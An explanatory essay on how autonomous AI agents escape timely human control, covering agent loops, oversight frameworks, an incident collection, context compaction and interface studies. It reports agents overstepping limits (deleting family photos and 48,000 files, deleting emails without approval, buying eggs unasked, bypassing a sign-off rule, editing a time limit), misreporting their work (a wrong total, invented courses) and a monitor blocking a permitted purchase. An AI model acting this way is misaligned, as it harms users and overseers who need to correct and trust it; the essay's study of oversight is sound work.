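# Reduced human control over autonomous AI agents: why errors are corrected late and who answers for them

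## What human control over an agent consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal a user has set, choosing and carrying out several steps with tools such as files, browsers or databases. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions and leaves any action to the user, an agent edits the file or places the order itself, and it may take dozens of steps before anyone looks. Human control over an agent means being able to tell what it is doing, to change its course, and to stop or reverse what it has done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats agents as a heightened risk because their autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. How hard it is to intervene depends a good deal on how the agent works and how it is set up.

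### How a run works

Suppose someone asks an agent to sort the files in a team's shared folder by project and remove the duplicates. The work from such an instruction to its result is called a run. The agent consists of a language model, which produces only text, and ordinary software that can act on the folder. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the cycle between the two in its developer documentation, and Bolin (2026) describes much the same cycle for OpenAI's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

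The software first sends the model the user's instruction, along with standing directions, a list of the available tools and any earlier conversation. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the software to do something, in this case list the folder's contents. The software does it, adds the result (say, 640 file names) to the text and sends all of it back to the model. The model then requests to open a few files to see which projects they belong to. Its next calls create subfolders, move files, compare likely duplicates and delete some of them. The model chooses each step using the results so far, so the plan can change during the run. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call, such as "I sorted the folder into nine projects and removed 112 duplicates."

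Control returns to the user only then. Bolin notes that a model could request hundreds of tool calls before that point, and that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the machine rather than its closing message. Likewise, the team cares about which files in the folder have moved and which are gone, and the closing message may describe those changes poorly.

Developers, the people who build agents, can limit the loop by capping the number of turns or the money spent on a run. Without a cap, according to Anthropic, the loop continues until the model finishes on its own. Permission settings determine which tool calls go ahead automatically, which the software blocks, and which trigger an approval prompt, a request that a person allow one action before the agent takes it. The model receives a refusal as another result and typically tries another approach or reports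 that it cannot go on. For example, if a user refuses a deletion, the agent may move the file to an "old" subfolder instead.

The system state is everything that determines what happens next in a run: the text the model is working from, its plan, its permissions, any actions still waiting, and the condition of the files and services it works on. Some of this changes without the user doing anything. When the accumulated text nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, the software replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. An instruction such as "Leave the Legal subfolder alone", typed in the first message, could disappear halfway through the run. Anthropic advises keeping lasting rules in a separate file that the software supplies again with every request, but this helps only users who know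 about it.

The one-sentence instruction also left a lot open, such as what counts as a project and whether two versions of a report are duplicates. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, regard this as unavoidable because an instruction in ordinary language never specifies the whole method, so a user who delegates a task also delegates discretion over how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how users and the agent divided decisions in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it), and each user message led to about ten agent actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. The percentages are approximate because a model attributed the decisions from transcripts. The study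 also excluded non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

### Supervised and unsupervised deployment

A check-in is a point in a run when a person sees what is happening or decides something. The folder run, with every permission granted beforehand, has two check-ins, the instruction and the closing message. The number of check-ins depends largely on the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the agent to use and sets its permissions and supervision. In a supervised deployment, the deployer expects a person to watch, approve actions or be able to step in while the agent works. In an unsupervised deployment, the deployer expects nobody to watch, and people see the results afterwards, if at all.

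Both kinds are common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 998,481 tool calls from outside developers' use of its models, 73% of which appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. That figure may be too low, because the Claude model that classified the calls could not see any review that took place further downstream. It may also overstate human control, because it can include people who click through prompts without reading them.

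*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents on a finer scale of five levels, according to the role they leave to the user. The paper's own example is a research report on the economic impact of generative AI. Applied to the shared folder, the levels are roughly as follows.

| Level | User's role | How the folder job goes | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
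| 1 | Operator | The user sorts the folder and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as finding every file about one client | Direct everything; the agent acts only on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent agree a plan and divide the work | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and sorts, and asks the user how to group unclear files | Pause it, comment and request changes, though perhaps not take over directly |
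| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off | Choose beforehand which actions need approval, then approve or reject them |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision and works around obstacles by itself | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement. They stress that this is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before each action, and a program that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. Although the risks of the top level of autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, they give a reason for building some agents at that level, which is that users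 can make the result worse by intervening when the material is too complex for them to follow.

The levels do not correspond exactly to supervised and unsupervised deployment. A deployer can leave a level 4 agent running overnight, when nobody will answer its prompts until morning, or have someone watch a level 5 agent, ready to switch it off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already on the market, uses the five levels to classify products but records separately which actions need approval, how users can see what the agent does and whether they can stop it. This separation is sensible because a level describes the role that a design offers the user but gives little indication of whether a person in that role can perform it.

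### What a person needs in order to oversee a run

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, addresses that second question. It argues that effective oversight has four components.

Knowledge is a realistic understanding of what the agent can and cannot do, how it tends to fail and what its controls are for. Observation means seeing and understanding what the agent does, including its intermediate steps, assumptions and final output. Control is the power to direct the agent's work, for instance by limiting which files it can reach or forbidding certain actions. Timely intervention means pausing, redirecting, reversing or shutting down the agent before errors compound. Timely intervention depends on the other three, but Passi and Singh found that builders of the systems they studied tended to provide it first, sometimes with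 some control, while neglecting knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easy to add, whereas a record of the agent's work that users can follow takes a lot of design. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were "always in control", on the grounds that the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it at any point.

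A pause button gives a user little control if she can't tell when to press it. Suppose an agent removing duplicates from a folder treats any two files with the same name as duplicates, and the folder holds two files called "budget", one from each of two departments. To save the second budget, the user has to pause the agent after it adopts this rule and before it deletes the file. If her screen shows only a progress bar, she can't observe the agent's actions, so she has nothing to object to. If it shows "Removing duplicate: budget", she can observe the action, but it will look correct unless she also knows that the agent compares names and not contents. Pausing at random would occasionally work, but it would take up the time she hoped to save. After pausing the agent, she would still have to find out which of the previous sixty actions relied on the same rule.

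A pause can help the user understand what the agent has done if she uses the time to read the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. But it is her reading, rather than the pause itself, that protects the files, and only if she can recognise the mistake when she comes to it.

Passi and Singh developed the framework alongside fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose members test agents on repeatable research tasks. The members review outputs and traces after a run instead of watching the agents continuously, so the fieldwork is a better guide to reviewing finished runs than to catching failures in progress. The framework's components are matters of degree ("adequate" knowledge, "sufficient" observation), which makes them more useful for working out why a supervisor failed than for certifying in advance that one will succeed.

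### A record of 695 incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, contains the broadest collection of cases in which human control over an agent broke down. The researchers used two public catalogues of harms and controversies involving AI, copied on 17 June 2026: the AIAAIC repository, with 2,249 records, and the AI Incident Database, with 1,505. To find cases involving agents, they searched for 98 named agent products, the catalogues' own "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". This gave 979 records, or 950 without duplicates.

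They then checked each candidate against the press reports behind it and removed 255, which left 695. Of those removed, 135 were excluded because the system was not an agent, 52 because it had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 because the problem did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. To test the procedure, two of the researchers independently screened the same 50 candidates, and their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They also checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, a third as many as it kept. All 23 fit the existing categories, which suggests that the set of categories is more complete than the collection of incidents.

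There are 12 categories, or failure modes, and one incident can fall under several. Five apply while the agent is working: people cannot tell what role it is playing, where its information comes from or what it is doing; they cannot constrain it; or it goes beyond what they asked for. Four apply after something has gone wrong, when nobody notices the error, nobody has time to act, an attempt to stop the agent fails, or nobody can repair the damage. The last three build up over time, as the agent's behaviour drifts, its permissions spread to new uses, or people come to depend on it.

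Wang and colleagues also sorted the incidents into two bands. In the 453 low-autonomy cases, the user directed the work or took part in it, and was present for each of the agent's contributions. In the 242 high-autonomy cases, the agent took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or observed. All 12 modes appeared in both bands, in different forms. One mode was confusion about an agent's role. At low autonomy, for example, chatbots on a Meta platform claimed to be licensed therapists. At high autonomy, a bot answered questions on Reddit for about a week while readers thought its comments came from a person.

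Wang and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on the set-up, above all on how much the agent does before the user is next involved, and not only on the underlying model. This is a plausible reading of the cases, but nobody tested it by experiment. A test would run the same model on the same task under different set-ups, which they recommend as a future method of evaluation.

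The counts cover incidents that journalists and others reported, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from them about how often failures happen. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many runs went well, and neither catalogue contains that. The larger number of low-autonomy cases does not mean that closely watched systems fail more. Many of those cases involve chatbots and voice assistants, which have been on the market longer, and the collection goes back to 2016, while most of the high-autonomy incidents come from its later years. Severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English are probably over-represented. The most awkward gap is that failures nobody noticed rarely enter a public record, so anyone using these incidents to study late detection is looking at errors that somebody eventually detected.

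### The argument from lost control to misplaced blame

Put together, these materials suggest an argument in five premises.

1. The longer the stretch of work people delegate, the fewer check-ins they have relative to what the agent does.
2. At a check-in, the user often cannot tell the system state.
3. So users notice errors and overreach late.
4. Because the means of stopping an agent and undoing its work are weak, late notice turns into lasting harm.
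5. People who could neither know what was happening nor act on it are poor bearers of responsibility for that harm.

Premise 1 is close to true by arithmetic, though a deployer can always add approval prompts, and the dispute is over how many a person will tolerate. It also applies to fewer runs than one might expect. According to Anthropic, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in interactive use of Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds in the months up to February 2026. Only the longest stretches were growing, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026 before falling somewhat. The premise matters more for long tasks, where Anthropic observes that approving every step becomes less practical, and for runs that nobody is watching.

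Premise 2 concerns information, and better interfaces could weaken it. A closing message that listed every deleted file with its reason would help the owner of the two budgets much more than one that gave only a total. Premise 3 holds only if nothing else catches the error first, such as an automatic test or a colleague who goes looking for the missing budget. The errors to worry about are silent defects, which produce no warning and pass the checks the user normally looks at. They lengthen the detection delay, the time or number of steps between an error and the moment someone notices it. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of agent failures, and the failures they rated as more severe were also rated as harder to notice. The study collected opinions and did not measure how long anyone took to notice a failure. Users who had experienced a failure rated it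 as easier to notice than those who had not, which may mean that experience teaches people what to look for, or only that people remember the failures they caught.

The intervention window is the time in which a person who notices a problem can still prevent its effect. Once it has closed, whether the damage lasts depends on whether rollback, a return to an earlier recorded state, is possible. If the shared folder keeps deleted files for thirty days, a user who discovers the loss on day three only has the inconvenience of restoring them. If it keeps none, the files might be unrecoverable even if the user notices within three seconds.

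Premise 5 is a moral claim, so no number of incidents could establish it. It rests on the common view that blame is fair only when a person could have known better and could have acted differently. Passi and Singh apply this view to users they call "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system's failure although they had little control over it. The obvious objection is that somebody chose to run the agent with so little control. A user who switched off every approval prompt to save time knew that she was giving up the chance to intervene. Wang and colleagues assign part of the responsibility to whoever configured the deployment, which is sometimes the user and sometimes an employer who gave her an agent and a quota, or a developer whose default settings nobody changed. If none of them meets the usual conditions for blame, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

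## Why an agent's system state is hard to understand

According to premise 2, a user at a check-in often cannot tell what state the system is in. That state consists mainly of the agent's context, plan, and permissions, the actions waiting to run, any subagents, and external files and services. Users normally see only a little of each, and one part can contradict another.

### The parts of the system state

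The context is the text the model works from at each step. The conversation the user sees only partly matches it. Some products also add notes from earlier runs to the context as memory. The difference grows with compaction, which replaces older text in the context with a summary. The user's screen may still show every word she typed, while the model has only a summary of the older text.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what these summaries leave out. They asked agents to rebuild an existing program from scratch and gave them three rules in the first message: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and do not derive the new program from the old one. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. They also examined recorded sessions between real users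 and coding agents, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Their explanation is that an agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading the files on disk, whereas a rule like "Leave the Legal subfolder alone" may exist only in the conversation.

A user could easily miss the loss because the work does not get noticeably worse. For two models that could take in a million tokens (fragments of words) at once, task scores hardly changed whether compaction came early or late. The finding about the three rules comes from only two programming tasks, and another model judged which rules were missing, so the exact proportions could easily differ elsewhere.

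*Lost in Context Compaction*, by a different group (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), traced the effect of such a loss. The researchers asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the user's condition. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. Repeating the condition straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

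The summary dropped the condition in 75 of the 100 sessions. In 47 of those, the agent happened to delete nothing, so a user watching for trouble would have concluded that all was well.

In a larger set of tests, the summarising models kept 17% of such conditions on average. This is not an estimate for commercial products, because most of the models were open-weight and the researchers had inserted the conditions into long conversations, some of them stitched together from unrelated pieces. The one proprietary model they tested, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the material. When software extracted the user's conditions into a separate list and attached it to every summary, over 90% survived, so much of the loss looks like a design fault that developers could fix.

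An agent's plan is harder to determine than its context, because the model may never write the plan out. Some products display a list of steps, but the list leaves out the options the agent rejected and the small choices it didn't report, and the next tool result can make the list obsolete.

Users see an agent's permissions as a settings page or an approval prompt, but they can't easily see how far those permissions reach once the agent is working through somebody's account. The 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon compiled include one in which Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and so bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes. Anyone who knew about the sign-off rule would have expected it to stop the agent.

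Actions can also wait in a queue where a user may be unable to see them. In another of the incidents, an attacker got into a trading agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to make the agent move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet.

A subagent is an agent that the main agent starts to do part of the job. It has its own context, so it receives a rule the user gave the main agent only if the main agent passes the rule on. The user may see only that the subagent started and finished, not what it did in between.

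The files and services outside the agent are in principle the easiest part of the system state to inspect, since the user can open the shared folder. But the agent's context holds only what earlier tool calls returned, and colleagues or other programs may have changed the files since then.

### One moment in the folder run

Suppose the folder run is a little over half finished. The software has compacted the context once, and the agent has given the Finance files, including the two budgets, to a subagent. The views available at that moment might differ as follows.

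| Part of the state | What is true | In the agent's context | On the user's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The Legal subfolder is off limits | Nothing about Legal, because the summary left it out | "Leave the Legal subfolder alone", near the top of the conversation |
| Plan | The next step will open Legal | "Sort the remaining subfolders" | "Step 3 of 5: sorting" |
| Permissions | The agent can delete any file in the folder, including colleagues' work | Every deletion so far has succeeded | "Folder access: on" |
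| Waiting actions | 40 deletions, one of them the only signed copy of a contract | A list of 40 file names | "Removing duplicates" |
| Subagent | It has deleted one of the two budgets | "Finance finished, 14 duplicates removed" | A tick beside "Finance" |
| Files | 629 files, three of which a colleague added during the run | 640 files, as first listed | "410 of 640 files sorted" |

The user can't settle these differences just by asking the agent. The rule about Legal is still on her screen but no longer in the main agent's context, so she would learn more by scrolling up than by asking which rules the agent is following. The missing budget is in neither place, so she would have to open the Finance folder or the subagent's trace to find out about it. She has no particular reason to do so, because the tick would look the same if the subagent had made no mistake.

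### Missing information

Wang and colleagues classed 38 of their 695 incidents as limited visibility, meaning that users cannot tell what an agent is doing, has done or is about to do. Nineteen occurred at low autonomy and 19 at high. At low autonomy, the user typically missed a single action. For example, an Alexa speaker in Portland recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees, and the couple found out only when the employee told them. At high autonomy, users lost track of a whole course of work. The count probably understates the problem, because incident records describe what a system did much more consistently than what its user could see at the time.

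In one of the high-autonomy cases, in February 2026, venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works directly on a user's files, to organise his wife's desktop. As dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* reports, the agent asked permission to delete what it identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photographs, more than 15,000 of them according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*.

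Davidov learned of this from the agent. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent wrote that its script had run a deletion command on "what it thought was a separate empty folder". The command bypassed the computer's Trash, and ordinary recovery tools failed. Davidov got the photographs back after Apple's support staff eventually pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days.

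Davidov was asked for approval and gave it, but the prompt described a category of files, so he could not see which files the agent was removing. It is unclear from the reports whether he approved the command that destroyed the folder or whether the loss came from a separate attempt to rename and reorganise the photographs. In either case, a list of the folders to be deleted, with the number of files in each, would have shown that the "empty" one held thousands. The evidence is thin, since all these reports rely on Davidov's own posts and screenshot, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* presents the whole case as an allegation.

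Agents can also fail to report that they are stuck. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Most used chatbots frequently, but none had used an agent. In an hour-long video session, each participant thought aloud while attempting two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

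Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. When this happened, Operator generally froze without showing an error message, and many users did not notice that anything had gone wrong. "I didn't realize it was failing," one participant said. Other users blamed the website, their computer's security settings, or themselves.

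The study does not report how many people missed an error. If anything, its conditions made errors easier to notice, because the interviewer periodically asked participants what they thought was happening, especially when progress halted. Someone using Operator alone at home gets no such prompts. Participants still liked the agents, with average usability scores between 70 and 91 out of 100 depending on the task and product, which suggests that user satisfaction is poor evidence that users understand what is happening.

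### Too much information

Manus has almost the opposite fault. It produces a detailed log of its actions, with links to intermediate results, but participants in the same study found the log hard to follow because dense, uniformly formatted text hid the important milestones. One described "almost an overwhelming amount of information". Shome and colleagues heard complaints about the logs both from participants who wanted only the finished product and from those who wanted progress updates so they could monitor the work. Reading more carefully would not always have helped, because people who don't know a tool can't easily judge how an agent is using it. Manus, for example, wrote one participant's slides in HTML, the language of web pages.

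Even experienced users have trouble understanding what an agent has done. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily, on runs lasting from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why, and all said they often or always felt overwhelmed by the volume of its output. They typically needed between half an hour and more than two hours to make sense of a run.

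Besides being long, a log lists events in the order they happened, which rarely matches the order of a reader's questions. To work out which deletions relied on the rule about matching names, the owner of the shared folder would have to find the step where the agent adopted the rule and then check every later deletion against it. She could ask the agent for a summary, and Suh and colleagues accept that this works when people know what they want to retrieve. But people are often still trying to discover what deserves their attention, and a user who has never wondered how the agent recognises duplicates won't ask about it.

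Better interfaces help people understand what an agent has done. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that separates the agent's reasoning, its tool requests and their results, shows how long each activity took, previews files and gives access to the traces of subagents. In a test, eight people answered questions about two traces, one of an agent training an image classifier and one of an agent improving a prompt for medical questions. Each person read one trace in AgentGUI and the other in an existing dashboard, and the researchers varied the order and pairings to avoid favoring either interface. Participants needed 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, or 38% less time (p = 0.023, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 43 tries if the interfaces were equally good). Accuracy rose from 80% to 93%,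 although one very low score on the dashboard accounts for part of that increase.

The study had only eight participants, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they were rather alike. The task was also easier than real oversight, because participants had specific questions to answer and guidance on where to find the relevant information, whereas a user reviewing a run has to think of the questions herself. Even so, answering the 14 or 15 questions per trace at 90 seconds each would take more than 20 minutes. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend checking an experiment that ran all night, but too long for checking a folder the agent has tidied.

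After their interviews, Suh and colleagues built Atlas, an interface for people who don't yet know what to ask. It shows a run as a tree, with the user's goal at the root and branches for the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, along with its recorded reasons. Users can trace any result back to the decision that produced it. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two long runs, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary workspace with a chat and files. Both versions gave access to the complete transcript, so the comparison tested how the record was arranged. With Atlas, participants reported that they understood the agent's decisions and outputs better and could connect them more easily to the research goal. They also reported a substantially lower workload. Participants rated their own understanding, however, and someone can feel well informed about a run and still miss a mistake in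 it.

### State that changes before anyone reads it

An agent's state is harder to read during a run than in a finished trace, because the agent keeps changing it. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports an incident in which Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. It had followed what InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes as pointers from a test copy to the developer's live files. Even on a clear display, the file names would have scrolled past at several hundred a second. AgentGUI's users needed 90 seconds to find one fact in a finished trace, and in that time the agent could have deleted most of the files.

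Slower runs have a milder version of the same problem, because the agent is seldom the only one making changes. Suppose the agent compiles its list of 40 duplicates at 10:00 and the user approves it at 10:20. If a colleague has edited one of the files in between, the user has approved deleting a file that is no longer a duplicate. Her decision was sensible given what the screen showed. Pausing the agent would stop its changes but not the colleague's, so the software would have to check each file again just before deleting it.

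Websites change too. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users of agents that operate a screen by clicking and typing. Users repeatedly complained that agents could not adapt when an interface changed, handled errors badly and gave poor feedback about them. The researchers selected posts that described problems, so the study shows what kinds of problems users have but not how often they occur.

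### Misleading accounts

Users have a lot to read and little time, so they tend to rely on the agent's reports. The model generates these reports from its context, so errors and omissions there are likely to carry over, and the model can also add false claims. One participant in the study by Shome and colleagues noticed that Manus had recommended courses that did not exist, even though it was working from web searches. Other participants saw agents repeat failed steps without detecting the failure. Operator, for instance, kept trying to use slide-making websites that it could not control.

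Agents can also be wrong about their own permissions. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to the user's location and then named the nearest McDonald's. Users should therefore check the settings, however imperfect, before relying on an agent's answer about what it can access.

The inbox experiment shows how an agent can be misled by its own inaccurate summary. The agent wrote the summary during compaction for use in the next stage of the run, and the user might never have opened it. Where the summary changed "suggest deletions" to "delete", the agent's later actions were consistent with the altered instruction in its context. If the user had asked what it was doing, it could have given a coherent answer that matched its actions but was wrong about what she had asked for.

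Checking the agent's work against the files can catch some of these errors. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked small models to produce 15 documents from a synthetic patient chart of 98 files. One model tended to save its work to locations that the software blocked, so some documents never appeared. A second model then compared the task with the transcript and the contents of the workspace, and told the first model what was missing. With one such audit, the first model's completion rate over 50 runs rose from 44% to 78%. The scoring checked only whether the documents existed, and this kind of audit would be much less useful for catching wrong figures in an existing document.

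Some of what an agent reports is reliable. In the Cowork case and the deletion of the 48,000 files, the agents reported the damage without being asked, so the users learned of it sooner than they otherwise might have, though only after the files were gone. The agents' explanations deserve less trust than their reports of what happened. Cowork's description of what the script "thought" was a plausible reconstruction, but a trace showing whether the agent had listed the folder's contents before deleting it would be much better evidence.

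### Whether more transparency solves the problem

One reply to premise 2 is that developers should show users more. The research on interfaces gives this some support, as do the Atlas interviews, in which every participant described delegating more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive. Developers who want people to use their agents therefore have a commercial reason to show the agents' work more clearly.

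The most informative test predates current agents. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues ran two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory, each with 60 participants whose average age was 21. Each participant supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages. A software agent named RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong, and participants had to use reports from their commander to reject the wrong ones.

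The researchers divided participants into groups of 20. One group received only RoboLeader's suggestions, a second also received the reason for each, and a third received the reason and the age of the information behind it. In the first experiment, the map showed possible hazards only on the convoy's current route, and in the second, it also showed those on the suggested alternative. The table gives the average number of wrong suggestions that participants accepted, out of six.

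| What came with the suggestion | Hazards shown on current route only | Hazards shown on both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| The reason | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| The reason and the age of the information | 2.65 | 1.50 |

When people knew little about the alternative route, giving them the reason cut their mistakes by about two thirds. Adding a single true and apparently relevant line, the age of the information, then undid most of the improvement. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because participants had no good way to decide whether an hours-old report still held. They interpret the extra mistakes as complacency, by which they mean accepting a suggestion without enough scrutiny.

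In the second experiment, the differences between the groups were too small to distinguish from chance. Even people who were given no reasons made few mistakes, presumably because they could compare the routes themselves. Different people took part in the two experiments, so comparisons between the experiments are less reliable than comparisons within each one. Still, the results suggest that seeing the situation directly can help a supervisor as much as an explanation from the agent.

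For the folder, that would suggest showing the user the two budgets side by side, with their departments, sizes and dates, rather than a longer explanation of why the agent treats them as duplicates. She could then see at once that they were different files. A line like "similarity confidence 0.82" might do harm, because she would have to guess whether 0.82 was high enough to justify deleting something.

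The result may not carry over to an agent sorting a folder. The simulation paused while participants decided on a route, each decision concerned a single suggestion, and the researchers had scripted RoboLeader's explanations in advance. An agent sorting a folder may keep working while the user reads, rely on one assumption in sixty actions, and give a reason that does not match how the model arrived at the step. In most of these respects the user has a harder job than the convoy's supervisors, and explanations are unlikely to help her more than they helped them.

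More transparency also takes time to use, and Zhao and colleagues point out that studying traces partly defeats the purpose of delegating. That time is easiest to justify after a long and important run, when the product supplies a full trace and a mistake can still be corrected. It is hard to justify at every step of a routine job, and a person cannot read several hundred files a second, however the information is displayed.

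An interface also cannot show a decision that nobody recorded. If the agent compared files by name instead of by content without recording that choice, the trace will contain the deletions but not the rule behind them. A user who read the whole trace would still have to infer the rule from the deleted files.

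## Unintended behaviour and choices the user never sees

The agent, not the owner of the shared folder, decided that two files with the same name were duplicates, and nothing on her screen showed this. Agents make many such choices during a run, most of them harmless. When one causes trouble, the agent can have gone wrong in different ways that call for different remedies, though users tend to say only that it went wrong.

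### Error, overreach and drift

An error is the right task done wrongly, as when the user asks the agent to remove duplicates and it deletes a budget that only looks like one. Overreach is acting beyond what the user delegated, as when she asks for a list of duplicates and the agent deletes them. Drift is behaviour that moves away from its purpose over many steps or runs. For example, an agent that tidies the folder every week might start by deleting exact copies, then near copies, and after two months every draft.

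A journalist's account in the Washington Post, republished by the NZ Herald, describes both an error and overreach by OpenAI's Operator. He asked the agent to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and logged it in to his grocery services, without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. He said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, or about $31 with delivery, fees and a tip, but reported the total as $19.68.

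The agent overreached by buying the eggs, since the user had asked only for information. It also made errors in choosing eggs at more than twice the price and getting the total wrong. Reading web pages more accurately might have prevented the errors, but an agent that read every price correctly could still have bought the eggs.

The clearest case of drift among the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected involved an agent running on Anthropic's Claude that managed an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give away stock. It set prices to zero and made purchases that included a live fish, and the business went broke. A supervisor who saw only the latest conversation could have found little to object to, because a shopkeeper might reasonably grant one discount. Somebody has to compare the agent's current behaviour with its original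 purpose to notice drift.

Wang and colleagues classed 261 of the incidents as boundary violations, in which an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated, and 56 as accumulated behavioural drift. Boundary violation is the largest of their 12 categories of reported failure, but it covers more than agents overstepping their task. It includes an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin and gave her blue eyes when she asked for a more professional headshot. That could equally count as a bad error in a task she did delegate.

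### When the instruction leaves a gap

The distinctions are harder to apply when the instruction doesn't settle a choice. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's Codex to choose the best-performing setting for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The plan listed two measures, accuracy and recall (the share of true cases that the classifier finds), without ranking them. One setting had an accuracy of 0.70 and found every true case, while the other had an accuracy of 0.80 but found a third of them. Codex picked the more accurate one, wrote the configuration, and explained its assumption afterwards.

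This choice is hard to call an error, because nothing in the plan ruled it out, and when Codex asked the user in a second run, the user also chose accuracy. It is not obviously overreach either, since a user who asks an agent to select a setting has delegated that decision. But if the classifier screened patients for a disease, missing two thirds of the cases would be a serious problem, and the plan did not specify which measure mattered more.

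Sun and colleagues offer a workable test. An agent must disclose a choice if it breaks an explicit constraint, changes what the task means or what counts as evidence, or risks substantial rework, or if the user would probably have decided differently had she known about it. The agent need not disclose routine mechanics. On this view, an agent may fill gaps in its instructions, but it overreaches when it settles something the user would have wanted to settle herself. The test is awkward to apply because the agent has to guess what she would have wanted, often with little information.

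The purpose of a rule can be as unclear as the purpose of a task. Passi and Singh recall that when Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist" in 2024, experiments ran over a time limit and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. If the researchers had set the limit to control costs, the edit was overreach. If the limit was a default value nobody had thought about, a human assistant might have made the same edit and mentioned it afterwards.

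Software can also be too cautious. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI sent ChatGPT Agent a photo of a faulty light bulb and asked for a replacement. A security monitor blocked the Amazon page on the grounds that he had never asked to buy one.

### How an assumption becomes a premise

A questionable choice is easiest to correct just after the agent makes it, before later steps rely on it. In another of the Codex runs, for example, the task was to compare a new search method with saved results from random search on 24 problems, and to keep the new method if its average score was lower.

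The process that ran the problems failed with a Windows permission error, so Codex switched to a fallback that ran them one after another. It kept the same seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, and treated the results as comparable with the saved ones. They were not quite comparable, because the original procedure gave each problem its own stream of random numbers and the fallback used one stream for all of them.

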